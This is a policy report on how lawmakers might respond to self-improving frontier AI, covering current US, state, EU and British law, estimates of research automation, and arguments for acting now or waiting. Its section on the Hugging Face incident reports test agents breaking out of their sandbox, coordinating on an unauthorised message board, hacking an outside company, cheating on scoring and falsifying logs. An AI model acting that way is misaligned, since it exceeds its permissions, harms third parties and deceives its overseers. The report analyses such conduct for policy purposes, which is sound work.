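# How national lawmakers can respond to rapid frontier AI progress and self-improving AI

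## What lawmakers are facing: fast progress, AI that helps build AI, and little binding law

Frontier AI legislation, most of it still in draft, governs how companies develop and use the most capable artificial intelligence models. Only a few companies build these models, most of them American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Legislatures have given the subject higher priority in 2026 because of two developments. AI systems now do much of the work of building their own successors, and during tests some have broken into computer systems that nobody had told them to access. There is still little binding law, and neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a statute on the safety of frontier models.

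### Models, agents and self-improvement

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, meaning that the same model can write software, draft a contract or work on a proof, while older AI tools did one job. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators have used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the laws of California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. However, a developer who finds a more efficient method can reach the same capability with less computation.

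An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent takes the next step itself. A company can run hundreds or thousands of copies of an agent at once.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, alter and run it. A House of Commons committee heard that developers cannot reliably recall some models once copies have spread, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. An order to withdraw such a model does little about copies people have already downloaded.

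Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without any public release. It may be the most important term here, because models that do AI research do it inside the company first. A law that applies only once a product reaches customers can miss that period entirely.

Automated AI research is AI research and engineering done partly or wholly by AI systems, including writing code, running experiments, diagnosing training runs that went wrong and choosing what to try next. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. People use the latter term loosely. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, applied it to systems that could build themselves "without human control", and called their arrival a dangerous tipping point.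 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) explains the term, as used in a bill before Congress, as AI helping to build new models "with little human involvement". The difference between "little" and "none" matters a good deal in a statute. Leading developers may already be getting close to the looser description, but full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, has not happened.

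Self-improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion. Each improvement could be harder to find than the last, or the computing power for experiments could run short, and AI would then keep improving itself without progress speeding up. Chan and colleagues think the preliminary evidence, though mixed, suggests that an explosion is possible. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academic researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so the warning comes partly from people who work at the companies that any law would cover.

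### Where capabilities stand in December 2026

In 2023, the best AI systems could complete AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds. Chan and colleagues report that by September 2026, the best systems were completing tasks that take experts hours to days. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

The newest example comes from cryptography. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that the National Security Agency had urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The day before, administration officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The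 two positions are compatible because replacing cryptography across a country's networks takes years, so it makes sense to start before the threat is immediate.

AI already outperforms human specialists in mathematics and in parts of cybersecurity, but the same systems still fail at things people can do. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI documented in September 2026, could not complete some of the company's own research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Current systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work. No developer has built superintelligence, the usual word for AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. In US executive branch documents, however, "super intelligence" now means AI in general, because President Trump ordered the branch on September 29, 2026 to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence",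 as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains.

Chan and colleagues write that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. But they also argue that AI companies may well automate AI research before most other jobs, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the work those companies know best. A system good only at AI research could then speed up the development of more general AI, which would reduce the time society has to respond.

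### The Hugging Face incident

An episode from July 2026 comes up in nearly every legislative argument about frontier AI. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had to exploit flaws in given programs and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. They were supposed to work alone on isolated virtual computers without internet access. OpenAI used weaker safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to find out what the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some may have had no known solution.

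Agents stuck on those tasks started leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service. They got onto the internet and looked for help on outside platforms. Over several days from July 10, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took a limited amount of private data. No human had directed any of this. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and in the same passage weighed that against the goal of solving the task.

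Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports their finding that more than 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 later took part in the attack. Some agents looked for ways to alter or hide the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, though METR called these small-scale.

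Most of the agents had already cheated to get the hidden answer, but they believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found it, so much of the attack was an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring system made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the breach first. Its security team stopped the activity on its systems, and the company disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI made its role public on July 21. The warning signs began much earlier, with the first message from one agent to others on May 12. In late May, an OpenAI team saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access. When the agents' traffic knocked out the internal service on July 4, a security team repaired it and wiped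 the message board without understanding what it was, and the tests resumed.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who opened an investigation in September, accuses OpenAI of knowing that the agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. The independent assessment did not establish when OpenAI became aware. The company's timeline supports a narrower charge, that one team had seen the behaviour and the leaders handling the July outage did not know what it meant. That charge may be more useful to legislators because it describes an ordinary communication failure within an organisation, which reporting duties and outside inspection are meant to catch.

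OpenAI (2026) stated on July 28 that the model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype it never intended to release. Rules that apply only at public release would not have covered it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Anthropic soon reported that its own models had escaped test environments and gained access to outside systems three times.

Legislators agree that the case is important but propose different responses. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports several. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the incident when they introduced a bill to make developers build "kill switches" that can rapidly shut down their models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, used it to argue for more resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body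 that tests frontier models. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system" and wants hearings and passage of the FRONTIER Act, an oversight bill she wrote with Obernolte. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks.

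The incident supports some of these more than others. A kill switch helps only after someone notices a problem, and OpenAI took two months to notice this one.

### The law as it stands

No US federal statute governs the safety of frontier models. Three states have enacted their own laws: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. These laws centre on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and Illinois also requires yearly independent audits. All three apply to any developer whose models are available in the state, wherever the company is based. The European Union's AI Act is also binding, and it covers more models because its threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Britain has no frontier AI statute.

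Most duties under the Illinois law, including audits, begin on January 1, 2028, almost eighteen months after the governor signed it, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Mondaq's description of the three state laws as essentially a national framework is therefore a little premature. The delay in Illinois is longer than the sixteen months it took for AI's share of Anthropic's code to rise from almost nothing to over 80%.

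The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements at the federal level. The Decoder reported that a June 2026 executive order lets developers submit models for government safety testing before release and explicitly rules out mandatory approval. On September 29, the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, external audits and board reviews. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January.

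"Voluntary" needs qualifying, because the administration has also used export controls, a power Congress granted for other purposes, to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns. Hashim and colleagues argue that a Senate bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, one question for Congress is whether an informal power over releases should have written criteria and limits.

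Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models, but it depends on developers' cooperation to do so. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory right of access to models and of any power to stop unsafe development. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers had set out more limited steps in October. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and said the government would consider how a cybersecurity bill could better protect essential services. Burnham now chairs a new Cabinet committee on AI and wants an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 next year.

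Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, under a Republican president. Lau and colleagues put the margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Three substantial frontier AI bills are circulating, one of them still a discussion draft. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas would survive into a final law, or on whether it should override state laws. The president has objected to anything that might slow the industry. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans there, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

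## How much AI research is automated, and whether progress could run away

A divided government in Washington may take a long time to pass a frontier AI law. The delay would matter more if AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over the research, because a law that Congress drafts around today's models could then be several generations out of date when it takes effect.

### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a developer uses its newest model for research inside the company. Copies of the model, running as agents, write code, run experiments and look for ways to train the next model better or with less computation. If they succeed, the next model is better at research, needs less computation to run, or both. If it needs less computation, the company can run more copies on the same chips. Putting the new model to work in effect gives the company a larger research staff to build the model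 after it.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because the loop is fastest there. A company can start using a better model almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate how many AI researchers a company could run by dividing the amount of text its models can generate in a day by the amount needed for one researcher's day of work. OpenAI can generate roughly 10^13 tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). In tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on up to eight hours of research. That works out at about 20 million researchers, and plausibly anywhere from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. The estimate assumes AI researchers that are as good as human experts and cost no more to run than current models. It also leaves out the chips they would need for experiments.

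Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, but people still did much of the work in this feedback loop, so a faster computer sped up only part of it. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement in AI speeds up more of the research process, until under full automation no step has to wait for a person.

### What could slow the loop down

Chan and colleagues name four frictions, and limits on data belong with them.

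Diminishing returns could slow progress. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and in computer chips, agriculture and drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate. Researchers on a very large staff also duplicate each other's work.

Computing power could be a harder limit, because researchers have to test ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers with too few chips would spend most of their time waiting. How hard the limit is depends on the size of the experiments they need. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce runaway progress. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit, since they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs by the same proportion. If researchers can learn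 enough from small experiments, the limit is much looser. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle whether they can.

The supply of internet text for training is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly got around this in mathematics and coding, where a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that a computer confirms as correct. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change training code and measure the result. The method works less well in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow laboratory experiment.

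Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and people still took as long to do the remaining 10%, the project would go only ten times faster. In economic modelling cited by Chan and colleagues, which covers both software and hardware, an explosion could still happen if automation spreads quickly enough. Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or for how long.

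Finally, some steps take time, however capable the AI agents doing the research are. For example, a frontier training run can last three months or more. Developers can repeatedly improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but it is unclear how much improvement this allows.

### Returns to research effort

Economists weigh growth in research labour against diminishing returns with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. If AI does all the research, each improvement in software adds research labour but also makes the next one harder to find. If r is below 1, the difficulty grows faster than the labour and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the two cancel out and progress continues at the same percentage rate. If r is above 1, progress accelerates until r falls, which it eventually must because computing has physical limits.

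Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes values below 1.

To turn r into a speed, Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

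dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and r is λ divided by β. Under full automation with a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β (r > 1).

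The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore raises the growth rate by about 31%, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the second takes about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Progress would become ten times faster after between eight and nine doublings, or about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

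This calculation measures time only from the point when AI research is fully automated. It assumes that r does not fall, that chips and data do not run short, and that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues themselves call the last assumption questionable.

The estimates of r may be too high because they come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips. Most of them also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. The λ value of 1.40 also looks odd, because it implies that twice as many researchers would produce about 2.6 times as much progress, although large teams usually duplicate work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the 17 months would increase to only about 23. But if r were even slightly below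 1, the tenfold acceleration would never happen.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) also objects that equations like this one treat improvement as continuous, whereas AI systems improve in steps. In the continuous equation, any r above 1 makes capability reach infinity by a particular date. Few if any researchers expect that literally, but it affects how sudden an explosion looks on paper. Ord proves that capability can grow this way only if the "generation time", the time each cycle of improvement takes, shrinks quickly towards zero. If each cycle has some minimum length, growth can still be faster than exponential, but capability remains finite at every date.

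Ord thinks there is likely a minimum time between AI generations. In his sketch, progress first runs at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over and the cycles get shorter. Once the cycles reach the minimum, progress settles at a much faster but steady rate, and it eventually levels off. This is less dramatic than a vertical line, but the fast period could still be far too fast for a legislature to keep up with. A compulsory waiting period before a new model may do research would directly lengthen the generation time.

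### How much research AI does now

AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, but writing code is only part of research. A closer measure of automation is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic put this share at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. People were still more closely involved in the remaining three quarters or so of the work. Anthropic chose the measure and produced the figures itself.

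OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

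It is harder to tell how much this speeds up research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies each researcher's effective output at least doubled. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation, which assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before.

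Surveying staff has its own problems. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, depending on how METR asked. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. When Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in a February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

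The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. They had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and about 15 interviews. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

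METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, mainly through AI helping people rather than working alone, and thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. New methods can speed up progress without any feedback loop. In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

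METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

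Staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and it is much larger than the doubling in the pace of progress. Some gap is expected, since faster staff still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough guess that AI progress doubles when staff work about five times as fast. If that is right, a true twelvefold gain would have more than doubled progress, so the staff are probably overestimating, or the gain is too recent to show up in the scores.

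Another measure is pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. The decline became much steeper in 2026.

That does not mean AI as a whole sped up by the same amount. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 because the company was making its gains at later stages of training. This slow baseline makes the recent change look larger. Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's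 *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

AI systems do much worse when they have to invent something by themselves. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's test of six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The models started from a highly optimised record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two cut training time by about 1% and 1.5%, while people had needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original.

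AI models can also fall short at everyday professional work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that score highest on its capabilities index, on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the best-known forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, which favour well-defined tasks that a computer can mark. Internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than those forecasts predict, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so this does not directly contradict METR's finding about that company.

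These results conflict less than they appear to. An agent that does an afternoon's engineering in minutes can greatly speed up a researcher without having good ideas itself. Anthropic's staff also use stronger models than the public ones in these tests. But a doubling that depends on human ideas is still far from a loop that runs without people, and better engineering agents alone may not be enough to produce one.

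### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five.

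Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers attributed the academics' doubts to not having seen the progress up close, and sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. The ideas in METR's training contest were unoriginal, which gives that view some support.

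The interviews are better evidence of the range of arguments than of how many researchers hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 10 of the 25 who took part came through personal networks and recommendations. The interviews also took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

### What lawmakers can infer about timing

The evidence shows that AI is already speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, where the best estimate is a doubling. It does not show when AI will do all of the research. Chan and colleagues extrapolate recent trends and project that AI systems will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028. A simple model that Kwa published in February, described in METR's *Notes*, puts 99% automation at around 2032. The first two dates fall within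 the Congress that sits from January 2027 to January 2029.

The 17-month estimate starts from full automation, and nobody knows when that will come, so it can't settle the question. It is more useful for planning how quickly a law would have to work. If r is around 1.4 and no bottleneck appears, progress would accelerate from today's pace to ten times that pace in less time than a single two-year Congress lasts. If r is below 1, that acceleration wouldn't happen, and lawmakers would have more time to catch up through the ordinary legislative process.

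Congress can't tell in advance from the growth rate which of these it faces. Ord shows that returns over a limited period are not enough to determine whether a process will explode. Even monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is compatible with a curve that never goes vertical. Better estimates would need figures on how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and on how long each generation of models takes to build the next. The companies hold those figures, which is partly why Chan and colleagues, Ord and OpenAI itself all favour some form of compulsory reporting.

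## The case for legislating now and the case for waiting

Congress does not know how fast AI research will accelerate, and it may not find out until the acceleration is well under way. Scholars of technology policy call this kind of problem the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, lawmakers can change its course easily but can't yet foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

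The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, applies a similar idea to AI under the name "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can jump before researchers have time to study the risks. A government that acts on weak evidence may pass useless or unnecessary rules, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm may come first.

### Amodei's change of mind

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he had previously supported only transparency laws and now wanted binding rules. In 2023 and 2024 he thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or misbehave dangerously on its own, but he did not know what form these risks would take, how to test for them or what would reduce them. He argued that detailed rules at that time would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the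 main dangers.

Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, Amodei wrote that when a company commits itself to a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. Statutes are much harder to rewrite than company policies, so Anthropic backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, their tests and any serious incidents. Lawmakers could use what they learned to write narrower rules later.

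He now wants compulsory outside testing and a government power to block a model's release. His main evidence is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that he thinks models like it could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He wrote only that risks from biological weapons "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting against human wishes "may not be far behind". So he was still asking Congress to act ahead of the evidence on much of what his proposal covers. The Hugging Face attack a month later provided some of the missing evidence. It is unclear how much the transparency laws contributed to the evidence, since the part he stresses most came from his own company's model.

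### Arguments for acting now

Congress is slow even when its leaders are interested. John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator, introduced an AI safety bill in November 2023. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, they were still revising it in September 2026. Over the same period, AI systems went from doing research tasks that take an expert seconds to doing ones that take hours or days. Even after a bill passes, agencies have to write rules and companies get time to comply.

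This shows that Congress should start early, but leaves open what it should pass. Rules written around the models of 2026 will go out of date quickly, and correcting them could take another three years. The argument for starting early is strongest for work that takes a long time whatever the rules are, such as hiring technical staff, collecting data and giving an agency the authority to update its tests.

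Some harms can't be undone. Nobody can recall the published parameters of an open-weight model or stop a pathogen once it is spreading widely, so a law passed afterwards can only limit the damage. But restrictions may only delay such harms. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists and prominent academic sceptics of emergency measures, make this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A delay of a few months can still help a lot, but only if hospitals and power companies use it to fix their systems.

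Competition gives companies a reason to break their promises. Legal scholar Kolt (2024) argues that leading AI companies underinvest in safety because they are under pressure to outpace rivals and because other people bear most of the harm when something goes wrong. Some staff seem to agree that companies can't solve this alone. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

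Companies sometimes hold back a model for safety reasons even when no law requires it. On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was delaying its Astra 6.1 model because it had not met safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). However, OpenAI was under Senate investigation at the time, and its president was due at the White House the next day. A developer under less scrutiny, with a rival about to overtake it, might release such a model anyway.

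Much of the evidence that cautious lawmakers are waiting for already exists inside the companies. OpenAI staff saw the agents' message board in May, two months before the public heard about it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, discusses a May incident involving the software package service RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both came to light only after the later Hugging Face attack. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants compulsory incident reporting and more visibility into internal deployment because companies' voluntary reports have "proven insufficient". If nobody has to disclose such incidents, Congress could wait for years without learning much. This is a strong case for reporting duties, but it does not by itself justify giving the government a veto over new models.

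### Arguments for waiting

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation. The best reason for his caution, which Amodei gave for his own earlier position, is that a legislature may write the wrong test into law. Companies would then have to keep passing that test, leaving their safety staff less time for unforeseen dangers. Bad rules can also last because habits and jobs come to depend on them. But waiting helps only if lawmakers learn something in the meantime.

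Compliance costs could protect the largest companies from competition, because even a small developer needs lawyers, documentation and staff time for an audit and has less revenue to pay for them. Congress can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies or scaling the duties to a company's size. The FRONTIER Act's audit requirements, for example, depend on a company's revenue and resources. Small companies can also be at a disadvantage without a statute. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials presented a voluntary testing framework in August, and that much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered.

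Delaying a model's release also delays its benefits to hospitals and laboratories, and foreign developers may use the time to catch up. On September 29, President Trump promised never to hold back AI, which he expects to matter more than the industrial revolution did, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* warned that the administration's own limits on model releases in June could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

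This matters far less for a 30-day review than for an open-ended halt. People who expect AI to spread slowly also have less reason to fear a short delay. If businesses need decades to reorganise around AI, getting a model a month late makes little difference to them.

Existing law may already cover part of the problem. Trump argues that the Justice Department and the FBI regulate AI automatically, and in June he told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. In March the White House asked Congress to rely on existing agencies instead of creating any new AI regulator, according to Newstex's *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators*. Reason's *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026) reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this a "try-first" approach.

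Criminal law works well enough against a person who uses an AI agent to steal data, but it is poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack because no human told the agents to break in and the main federal hacking offences require intent or knowledge. Prosecution also comes after the harm, so it does not give officials the right to inspect a model that has not yet caused any.

### AI as a normal technology

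*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the most developed case against emergency measures. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal in this sense.

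In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) used the electrification of factories to explain the timescale. Factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. It took 40 years to work out that electricity allowed them to reorganise the whole factory around the assembly line. Narayanan expects AI to need similar changes in how people work. But he now adds that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. Lawmakers who rely on his view therefore need a way to tell whether such a break has occurred.

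Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can do damage without first reorganising a business. They propose strengthening defences. When automated tools became far better than any human at finding software vulnerabilities, nobody restricted them, and defenders used them to fix their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI handled the same way, with more security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

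The comparison is useful but incomplete, because those earlier tools left people to decide what to do about the flaws they found, while the agents in July found flaws and exploited them without instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May, before that happened. They accept that defenders may have a difficult period and that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

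They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts activity before harm occurs, burdens companies not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. Licensing by executive order could do all three, while a reporting law passed by Congress would do very little of any of them. Much of their argument is therefore about how to legislate rather than whether to.

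### Do companies want rules for their own benefit?

Some critics distrust the calls for regulation because of who is making them. In September, Amodei proposed slowing AI development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Trump then asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, described the calls as "naked political activism", according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

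Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's example is Amodei's plan to put independent evaluators inside AI companies. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that they are not independent if the company or its investors pay them as much as its staff. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron.

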